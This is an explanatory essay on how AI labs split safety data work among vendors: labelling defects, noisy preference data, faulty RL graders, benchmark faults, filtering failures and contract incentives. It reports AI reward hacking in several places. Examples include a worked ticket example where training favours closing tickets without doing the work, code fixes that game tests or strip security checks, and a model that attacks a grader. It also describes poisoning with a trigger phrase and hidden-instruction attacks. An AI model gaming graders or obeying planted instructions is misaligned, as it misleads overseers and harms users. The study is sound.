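# Accountability and incentives for safety when AI data work is split among many vendors

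## Who does what in an AI data pipeline?

The companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rely on people outside their staff for much of the human judgement that goes into those models. A chatbot's underlying model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. It then goes through further training in which people show it the behaviour its maker wants or grade it on that behaviour, including how it responds to dangerous requests. From here on, "lab" means a company that trains a model and releases it under its own name, and "data vendor" means an outside firm that a lab pays to label, write, filter or test data or models. Five kinds of work matter for safety.

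| Work | What it produces | A small example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Human judgements attached to items of data | A worker reads a message and marks it as a threat or as harmless |
| Preference data | Records of which of two model answers a person judged better | Of two replies about sleeping pills, the worker picks the one that warns against drinking alcohol with them |
| RL environment (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward) | A simulated task with an automatic grader | On a copy of a holiday-rental site, the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom flat on given dates, and a program checks its answer |
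| Filtering | A dataset without the harmful, false or unwanted items | A program drops web pages that explain how to build a bomb |
| Red-teaming | Known ways of making a model behave badly, so that the lab can fix them | A tester hides an order in an email and sees whether the model, asked only for a summary, obeys it |

### One batch of safety data, from guidelines to release

Suppose a lab wants its chatbot to handle questions about medicine overdoses. A bad answer could help someone hurt themselves, but refusing to answer could leave a frightened parent without help. This example is invented, but the practices in it come from real firms.

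The lab begins with written guidelines on what a good answer contains, when to refuse, and how to grade the cases in between. These can be very specific. Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* describes rules that contractors applied when they tested Meta's chatbot. Scale AI, one of the best-known vendors, left at least seven confidential Google manuals in public view, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. In them, Google listed weaknesses of its Bard chatbot and explained to contractors how to address them. Scale tried, inconsistently, to hide which client a project belonged to, but some of the manuals still carried Google's branding. Buyers are commonly kept secret further down the market too. Dias (2026), in *Data Work is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes people who sell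 selfies and videos of their homes through data platforms, often without knowing who is buying.

Next, the guidelines go to one or more vendors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 states that data work platforms supply workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that Anthropic's procurement contracts contain standards for those workers' wellbeing. The passage does not name the platforms. Smith (2025) reported that Meta hired reviewers for its chatbot conversations through two platforms, Alignerr and Scale's Outlier. When a lab uses two vendors, each sees the guidelines and its own share of the work, but sees the other's answers only if the lab shares them.

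The vendor may employ the workers, hire them as freelancers, or subcontract the job again. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, also describe "complex webs of contractors" there.

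A lab can monitor and control data work directly even when a long chain of contracts separates it from the workers. A Kenyan worker at the outsourcing firm Sama told Arends that she and her colleagues did everything on Meta's software, while Sama tracked only their hours. Meta's system recorded productivity and bathroom breaks. She said Meta emptied the workers' task queues around midnight on the day a Swedish newspaper published an exposé of Meta's camera glasses. If her account is right, Meta could see and control the work more closely than Sama could. This matters for any argument that a lab could not have known what its vendor's workers were doing.

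For the overdose batch, the worker at the end of the chain sees a question, two answers, a grading guide and a time limit. A communications specialist whom the Turkish news site Bianet calls Victoria did this sort of work for a leading lab through a broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and assignments that ran over went unpaid. The grading guides kept changing, and team leads seldom answered questions about them or about broken tasks. This is one worker's account, so it can't establish how common these conditions are. But under them, a safety judgement can go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith, because a worker who is unsure whether the latest guide still allows an answer to name a dose, and who gets no reply, has to guess.

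The judgements then go back up to the vendor, which ordinarily checks them before sending them to the lab. Barber and Denain, who gathered interviews and written comments from 18 people at labs and RL-environment firms for the research group Epoch AI, report that labs pay the large data providers partly for quality assurance and supervision. This checking is hard to do well. One researcher at a younger lab wondered how anyone could be sure that contractors were not simply getting a language model to do the task. The lab can re-check a sample of what arrives, but unless the contract requires more, it receives a file of choices that doesn't show which subcontractor's worker made each one or which questions went unanswered.

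The lab usually filters the data next, though vendors also sell filtering. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and sorting data with classifiers, programs that assign items to categories. A crude filter could undo the vendor's work. For example, a filter that drops everything mentioning a lethal dose would remove careful warnings along with dangerous advice. The vendor may never learn of this. Founders of RL-environment firms told Barber and Denain that they often cannot say how a customer uses what they deliver.

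The lab then trains the model on the batch together with its other data. With preference data, a lab commonly trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its scores to adjust the chatbot. In an RL environment, an automatic grader supplies the score, so a faulty grader rewards the wrong behavior, and the model can learn to exploit the fault (reward hacking). After training, nobody can identify which part of the model came from one worker's choice. Labs do monitor training. Anthropic, for example, automatically screened 15% of the transcripts from Opus 5's reinforcement learning and used layered summaries to inspect more than a million training transcripts. Such checks examine the model's behavior, so they can reveal a bad pattern without showing which purchased item caused it.

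Labs test a model before releasing it. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house but also used outsiders, including Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking models. One test came from a public competition and contained 1,130 attacks that used hidden instructions. Given 15 tries, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) said that employees, contract workers and outside vendors had all red-teamed the company's Llama 2 model. An outside red-teamer typically works from the model's responses, without access to the guidelines, labels or filter. If it finds that the chatbot gives reckless advice about overdoses, it can report the problem, but only the lab, whose name is on the product, can look for the cause.

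### The market in 2025 and 2026

The firms involved are hard to count because buyers rarely say whom they use. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which human annotation services they had used to develop their models. Partly for that reason, SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, mapped the suppliers itself from public documents. Its March 2026 report, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva), cites the business database Crunchbase, which lists almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling. By SOMO's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon uses 18, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. The total may be higher, because private contracts leave few public traces.

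A handful of firms take much of the money. Mercor, a San Francisco company that began as a hiring platform, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which takes these figures from financial documents, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. The Information separately reported that Handshake, once a job site for graduates, was approaching $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue and supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article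 that draws on Fast Company. One widely repeated forecast, of a $10.2 billion market by 2034, looks far too low compared with these figures, though gross revenue includes the money that vendors pass on to workers.

Workforce figures deserve more suspicion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that the company's network has more than five million experts, but Dagens PS reports that he put it at over 100,000. The same article gives Mercor's average pay as $111 an hour and its daily payout as just over $4 million, which works out to roughly 36,000 paid hours a day, or about 4,500 people working full time. On either count, most of the network must be idle on any given day. Surge counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands, and nothing public shows how many are active.

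Building RL environments has become a separate business. Barber and Denain were told that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a complex product such as the office messaging app Slack perhaps $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much, which gives labs a strong reason to accept environments that their rivals also train on. A flaw in a shared environment can end up in several companies' models.

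The supply of data work is less concentrated than that of models or computing hardware, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of participants' shares, which is 1 when one firm has everything and close to 0 when there are many small equal firms. Data work scored 0.026, models 0.036, and computing hardware 0.054. This means the 559-firm data network was as spread out as 38 equal firms would be, compared with 28 for models and 18 for hardware.

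This is weaker evidence of a competitive vendor market than it looks. The 559 firms include buyers as well as sellers, and Google and OpenAI are among the best connected. The shares are based on the number of reported relationships, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth hundreds of millions. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would show more concentration, and the vendors' sales figures also suggest this. The market has hundreds of peripheral firms and a few very large central ones, which serve labs that compete with one another. Mercor wants to take on more Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

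### Why labs spread the work, and what they keep

The simplest reason to use several vendors is capacity. Dagens PS reports Foody's estimate that demand from the labs is three to four times what Mercor can deliver, so a lab in a hurry could not get everything from Mercor. Vendors also give labs access to workers. One founder told Barber and Denain that the big providers simply "have the guys". Vendors can staff a project faster than a lab can hire, and they reach people whom a lab would struggle to find by the hundred, such as practising doctors and lawyers.

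Using several vendors also gives the client bargaining power. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client keeps several contracts running and can shop around. Google ended its contract with the Australian vendor Appen in 2024, when it was providing about 30% of Appen's revenue, and said the work would go to new suppliers. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs. Having other suppliers also protects a lab when a relationship with one vendor breaks down. For example, Google moved to leave Scale after Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of it, and Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in 2026.

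Splitting a project among vendors keeps any one of them from seeing all of a lab's plans. This is a plausible motive for splitting, though labs do not publicly give it. But each extra vendor could also leak what it does see. Barber and Denain heard that labs build environments in-house to protect confidentiality, to use expertise they already have, especially in AI research, and to avoid paying the vendor's margin. Mercor, for example, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of the same financial documents. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Even labs that outsource heavily tend to keep control of the guidelines, the final choice of data, the training run and the decision to release.

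### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, which causes trouble when work passes through a chain of firms. Responsibility is for a task. The worker is responsible for comparing two answers with the guide, and the vendor for checking a sample of the comparisons. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The worker is accountable to the vendor, which can drop her from the project, and the vendor is accountable to the lab, which can take its business elsewhere. Neither is accountable in any practical sense to the person who asks the chatbot about an overdose and has never heard of them. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it depends on statutes, courts and contracts. A firm can be liable for another firm's faulty work or escape liability for its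 own.

Disputes over working conditions show that a company can oversee data work without accepting responsibility as the employer. According to Arends, Meta supplied the tools and tracked the work in Nairobi, but when Sama laid off more than 1,000 people after losing the contract, Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law. Silva notes that Google and Meta have also rejected employer responsibility in court and attributed it to their vendors. These cases concern pay and jobs, and a court might reason differently about an unsafe model.

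When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them to account for it, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Cen and colleagues connect this problem to David Widder and Dawn Nafus's earlier interviews with AI engineers, which suggest that people who build one component take responsibility for that component and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. In the overdose batch, the chatbot could still tell someone the wrong dose even if the worker followed the guide, the vendor met its agreed accuracy rate, the filter ran as designed and the red-teamers completed every attack on their list.

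## What defects come out of outsourced data work, and who catches them?

The worker in the overdose example read both answers before choosing one, but on some real projects, vendors have paid people for judgements those people never made.

### Labelling that nobody really did

The best-known case is Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale AI hired contractors to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells a June 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc., which had obtained internal Scale documents. Between March 2023 and April 2024, "spammers" flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts, and clients sometimes required particular degrees. But a former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that nobody verified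 the degrees, and that Scale once sent the manager's team 800 spammers. Many spammers got paid because the reviewers could not catch them all. Some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from.

Scale's staff noticed the problem at the time. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect machine-written text. Some memos called for turning away or removing contributors from entire countries, including Kenya and Egypt, which is a very crude way to find bad work. The public learned of this more than a year after the period the documents cover. Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents concern what workers submitted, and nobody outside the two companies knows how much of that Google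 received or trained on.

Chatbots have made this kind of cheating easier to do and harder to spot. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. They said colleagues had lost their places for handing the work to a chatbot, and one admitted having done it. Mercor, which had hired two of the interviewees, said that its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Other contractors do some of the checking. Their written instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion, all of which a careful cheat can avoid.

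Another contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A check for machine-written text would miss this, but a golden question (a task with a known answer, hidden among the ordinary ones) might catch it.

Researchers who buy data from online crowd workers have tried to measure how many use chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a chatbot. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment, in which about 30% used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers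 not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. These figures are old, and summarising is an unusually tempting task to hand to a chatbot, so I would not apply them to a vendor's doctors and lawyers.

More recent evidence suggests that buyers have trouble detecting machine-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen machine-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. Only five of the 44 used detection software. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

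Careful checking can also be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers threw out the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers. They still had to pay all 41, so the price of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Screening workers beforehand helps only if the person who passes the screening does the job. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people selling accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Scale's Outlier platform.

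If workers on the overdose batch pasted the questions into a chatbot, the lab would be paying for human judgement and getting another model's answers, including its mistakes. The batch might look unusually good. Veselovsky and colleagues found that chatbot-assisted summaries were of high quality but much alike. Two workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, so a vendor that measures quality by agreement could rate them above two workers who thought about the question themselves.

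### How many preference labels are wrong?

Preference data has no answer key, so any error rate depends on the method used to find errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who made the judgements | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
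| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Flagged labels are only suspected to be wrong, and these figures do not come from checking labels by hand. SHP comes from online forums, so its figure is weak evidence about paid labelling. Still, a buyer who knew only that people had labelled a dataset could expect anywhere from a few percent to well over a third of its labels to be suspicious. The literature review in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts the noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

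The evidence of labeling errors in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, goes beyond flagged labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the 25% of its labels that their own model scored as backwards, then trained one chatbot on the original labels and another on the altered ones. The second improved more, so the reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced, though some of the reversed labels may have been correct.

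For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 answers that crowd workers had preferred to an alternative in the "harmless" part of the same dataset. In only 11.8% did the model refuse or explain why the request was harmful, as one would hope. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. The audit appeared more than two years after the dataset was released, and by then developers had used the dataset to train over 200 models.

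The workers can't fairly be blamed for most of this. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm and asked them to pick the more harmful of two answers, so when both were harmful, a correct judgement still favoured the less harmful one. A vendor could have checked every judgement against those instructions and found nothing wrong. The defect was in the task, which Anthropic had designed, and it became a problem when later developers took "less harmful" to mean "safe".

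Safety labels can also depend on which workers are on the project. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't prove that the new verdicts were right, but it means a vendor's staffing decisions can change what a lab's model learns to treat as dangerous, even when every worker is trying to rate well.

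### Graders that reward the wrong thing

In an RL environment, a fault in the grader affects every attempt the model makes at the task. Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important sign of quality. One researcher gave the example of a model that is supposed to fix a bug but looks up a later version of the software that already contains the fix. A founder said that checking a grader takes "many many iterations". Models had become better behaved over the previous year, but reward hacking was still a top concern.

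A lab researcher also complained that environment builders use AI to quickly generate buggy copies of websites, leaving "a large amount of useless bad environments". Several people said it was hard to grow without losing quality. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Buyers and sellers agree on the problem, though they offered impressions rather than counts. Cheap tasks can also waste money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in this business, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a faulty task that cost $200 could waste twelve times its price.

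Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, made similar complaints in a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space. Some environments crash under light use. Others return old data after the model has changed something, or keep data from the previous attempt, so the model gets rewarded or punished for things it didn't do. In Auriel W's experience, these faults can ruin a training run. The lab finds them by reading records of what the model did. As a rule of thumb, Auriel W recommends that the lab fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail.

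One of Auriel W's examples is a customer-support task whose grader checks whether a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved". It never checks whether the customer still has the problem. To see what this teaches, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a ticket about a missing refund (the numbers are invented):

- In six attempts it tries to arrange the refund. Three succeed, and it marks the ticket resolved, for a score of 1 each. In the other three it can't find the payment, says so and leaves the ticket open, for a score of 0.
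- In two attempts it marks the ticket resolved without doing anything. Each scores 1.

The average score is 0.625. A common training method makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that score above the average and less likely to repeat those that score below it. Closing the ticket without doing anything scores 1, which is 0.375 above the average, while honestly trying scores 0.5 on average, which is 0.125 below it. Training therefore shifts the model towards closing tickets without looking at them, and most strongly discourages it from admitting that it couldn't solve the problem. The lab would see the average score rise, which looks like progress if no one reads the attempts.

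Real training data contains errors of this kind. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 examples from a public dataset that researchers had used to train a coding model, keeping each example because its code passed the task's tests. Rajan ran the code beside the correct solution and found that 19.4% behaved differently in a situation that the task description covered. No person labelled the cases, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless. With a second AI reviewer, the share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough.

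One of the wrong fixes found the exact place in the data that the test examined and skipped it. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. A third removed two security checks from a component that issues login tokens. All three passed the tests, so the model learned from them as examples of good work. Rajan found them only after the dataset was public, although running the comparisons cost just $45.88 in model fees.

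Whether a grader looks sound also depends on which model attacks it. Rajan asked AI models to write wrong solutions that would still pass the tests on 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8%. A grader could therefore pass a vendor's inspection and later fail against a stronger model that trains on it. A larger audit, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), ran three models on 1,860 public tasks and found that 409, or 22%, could be passed without doing the task.

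Builders sometimes catch their own mistakes. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports that a model attacked the machine that ran the grader instead of doing the work, and traces this to a submission requirement the builders had left out of an early version of the tasks.

It is less clear how much faulty graders damage the finished model. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in real coding environments spread into broader misbehaviour, but also an experiment in which leaky tests changed later performance by only 0.20 points. These results are compatible because a model can learn to cheat and still score about as well as before. A lab that tracks only the model's scores could therefore miss the change.

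### Tests that give the wrong result

Labs use benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems, to judge what a model can do. One of the most popular was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI built it in 2024 with outside software engineers, who screened 1,699 tasks for faults. Three experts reviewed each task independently, which is probably more checking than most outsourced data gets.

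Eighteen months after SWE-bench Verified was released, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which it picked because models struggled with them. At least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% had serious faults. Because of how OpenAI picked the tasks, this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of it. Most of the faulty tests rejected correct answers. One required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

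OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built by the data vendor Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers identified 249. The best models' scores had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Rajan reports that the benchmark's maintainers repaired or retired 480 tasks for a second version, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then tried a simple attack on 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that 23 still accepted wrong solutions.

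These benchmarks measure programming skill, but OpenAI also uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a lab is checking whether the model could help with a cyberattack. When the lab is checking whether the model writes secure code, accepting incomplete work is the worse error. In both of OpenAI's audits, a user of the benchmark found the faults after the industry had relied on the scores.

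### Harmful data that gets through

A filter's failures are hard to see because nobody looks closely at most of what it lets through. One documented case is LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images and captions from the web. Chehbouni and colleagues recount that it was taken down after Thiel, an outside researcher, reported in 2023 that it contained child sexual abuse material. The dataset had already been released, so others could have downloaded it and trained on it. Because LAION-5B was a public dataset, the case is not evidence about any commercial vendor's filters.

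While auditing SWE-benchVerified, OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which meant that test material had got into the training data. When filtering fails to keep such material out, a model can pass the test by remembering the answers, and the lab may mistake this for ability.

Deliberate tampering needs surprisingly little material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes on data that included a small number of malicious documents. One hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 made every model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while it otherwise behaved normally. The attack worked even on the largest model, which was trained on over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The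 malicious documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

The pattern was similar in later training, when labs often use data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but that researchers know less about how practical this would be. Further training on clean data also weakened the effect in one of their experiments. A lone worker who picks bad answers out of resentment wouldn't produce the same effect, because scattered bad choices don't teach a model to respond to one hidden signal.

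Still, the result is a problem for a lab that relies on spot checks. If a delivery of a million items contains 250 malicious ones, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. Reading 10,000 raises the chance to about 92%, but the reviewer must still recognise the item as malicious.

### Why there is no error rate by vendor

The closest thing to a public comparison of vendors is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia. It names the firms that labelled its dataset, which is rare. Scale AI managed the workers for general, science and programming questions, and a firm called Translated managed those for questions in languages other than English. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, Scale's three groups scored between 0.894 and 0.897, and Translated's scored 0.857.

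Scale's higher agreement doesn't show that it did better work, because the firms handled different questions and workers can agree and still be wrong. Nvidia had also removed outlying judgements and dropped examples with large disagreements before calculating the scores, so some of the agreement comes from this filtering. Scale's workers tended to make strong choices, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors may have trained their workers differently, though the questions could also explain the difference. A lab that merged the two sets without noticing this might train its model to reflect a vendor's habits as well as people's preferences.

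Vendors have some of the missing information. Scale's internal documents, for example, described the spam in Bulba Experts. But vendors don't publish how much bad work they catch or deliver, and labs rarely publish what they reject.

The defects that become public are a skewed sample. Journalists hear from workers who are unhappy enough to talk, and they write about famous companies. Researchers audit the datasets and benchmarks they can download, which are often older or less carefully made than what a lab buys privately. Buyers usually don't publish audits of their private purchases. Scale comes up repeatedly here partly because it is large, has leaked documents and built a benchmark that outsiders could inspect, and a smaller vendor with a worse record could have gone unnoticed.

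## What makes a single vendor take care over safety?

Scale's staff knew about the spam in Bulba Experts while it was happening. How hard a vendor works to stop such problems depends partly on how much they hurt the vendor. This is easiest to see with one lab and one vendor.

### Hidden effort and late results

Suppose the vendor handling the overdose batch could pay pharmacists $20,000 to review the answers, and the review would cut the chance of a serious defect from 10% to 2%. If a defect would cost the lab and its users $1 million, the review would prevent $80,000 of expected harm, four times its cost.

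If the lab traces a defect to the vendor, it will end the contract, and the vendor will lose $500,000 in future profit. But the lab traces only one defect in ten, because defects appear months later in a model trained on many other batches too. Skipping the review therefore costs the vendor an expected $4,000 (8% × 10% × $500,000), and a vendor that cares only about money will skip it.

Economists call this moral hazard. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, describes it as a problem that may arise when people share a risk and their private actions change the odds. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the standard model, which needs only a few symbols:

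- The vendor chooses an effort e, which the lab can't see, and bears its cost, c(e).
- The result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck. The lab sees x but can't separate the effort from the luck.
- The lab pays s(x), a rule that both sides agree in advance, and keeps x − s(x).
- The vendor ends up with u(s(x)) − c(e), where u is how much it values the money.

The lab sets the payment rule knowing that the vendor will then put in whatever effort best serves its own interests. With a fixed fee, the vendor earns nothing for extra effort, so it does the minimum. If the fee depends on the result, the vendor works harder but can lose money through bad luck, and a vendor that dislikes risk will demand higher pay for taking that risk. The lab usually gets less care or pays more than it would if it could watch the work.

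If a vendor that didn't mind risk took on the entire gain or loss from its work, it would choose the level of effort that was best for both sides. For safety data, this would mean paying for the harm done by a model with perhaps hundreds of millions of users, which few vendors could afford.

Better information also helps. Holmström's "informativeness principle" holds that another measurement is worth using in a contract if it reveals something about effort that the existing ones don't. If the information arrives late, the lab should delay some of the pay until then. For example, it could hold back a fifth of the fee until it has trained and tested the model. However, as *How Humans Help LLMs* points out, labs mix each worker's answers with other people's and with machine-written data, so the finished model's performance is a very poor guide to one worker's care. A vendor that supplied a large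 part of the data would be easier to judge by the model's performance, but the lab would still have to check the answers directly.

### Checking answers that have no answer key

*How Humans Help LLMs* models a worker who compares pairs of answers. The worker reads carefully and gives a real preference on a share η of the items, and picks at random on the rest. The paper compares two ways for the lab to estimate η.

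The usual way to check whether a worker is careful is to have an expert judge a sample of the same items and count how often the two agree. But careful people also disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer answer A, and experts split the same way. A careful worker will then agree with an expert only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a worker who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time.

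The alternative, which the paper calls self-consistency monitoring, is to show the worker some items twice. A careful worker will usually give the same answer both times, while one who flips a coin will do so only half the time.

In both cases the chance of a match is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how much the check reveals. For expert checks, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful worker prefers A and q is the chance that the expert does. For repeated items, c is 1 − δ, where δ allows for careful workers who change their minds. The table uses the 70% example and sets δ at 0.02, as the paper does in its simulations.

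| Share of items the worker treats carefully | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 56.4% | 89.2% |
| All | 58% | 99% |

Distinguishing 56.4% from 58% through expert checks takes a very large sample. Real datasets mix close calls with easy ones. On three of the four datasets in the paper, a lab would need to check 100 to 500 items per worker to reduce the error to a reasonable level, even with an ideal expert who knew exactly how people's preferences split. If each worker labels 1,000 items a week, the lab might as well pay the experts to do the labelling. The fourth dataset had mostly clear preferences and needed far fewer checks.

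Repeated items cost less than expert checks, but they catch only random carelessness, which is the kind the model assumes. A worker who always picks the longer answer will answer a repeated item the same way, as will one who has misread the guide and thinks that no answer may ever name a dose. A worker who asks a chatbot each time will be nearly as consistent. A lab needs experts to catch these mistakes. Expert checks should work better for safety than for matters of taste, because a clear rule about overdoses leaves careful people less room to disagree.

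### Paying for what the checks find

Once the lab has a measure of care, it can tie pay to it. A binary contract pays a bonus to any worker who meets a set threshold. A linear contract pays a little more for each check the worker passes. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares both with an ideal in which the lab can see η directly, and calculates how fast the lab's shortfall from that ideal shrinks as it checks more items.

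With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(I × n × log n) under a binary contract and 1/(I × n) under a linear one, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the worker's care. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the shortfall to about a hundredth under the linear contract, but only to about a fourteenth under the binary one. The paper also proves that no contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one. These rates leave out constant multiples, so they don't settle which contract is better when the lab can run only a few dozen checks.

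The binary contract does worse than the linear one because workers adjust their effort to the pass mark. As the checks become more accurate, anyone comfortably above the mark is almost certain of the bonus and can ease off until they are only just above it. At that point they could still lose the bonus through bad luck, so the lab has to compensate them for the risk. Under a linear contract, any extra care raises a worker's pay. But *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that a pass mark has the advantage of letting the lab keep effort within a chosen range.

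The choice of check matters at least as much as the choice of bonus. The Fisher information is c²/(1 − c²η²). For the worker in the table who is careful 80% of the time, one repeated item gives as much information as 96 expert checks on those 70–30 items.

All these rates assume that the worker dislikes risk. If the worker doesn't mind risk, only average pay matters, so a linear bonus reaches the ideal however few items the lab checks. A vendor with dozens of contracts probably minds risk less than a freelancer does, so a lab might get good results from a small audit if a large bonus depends on it. Weaker checks need steeper bonuses, though. In the example above, expert checks would need a bonus about six times as steep as repeated items would. To keep the total cost the same, the lab would have to lower the base fee, perhaps below zero, in which case a vendor with bad results would owe the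 lab money.

### Golden questions and planted mistakes

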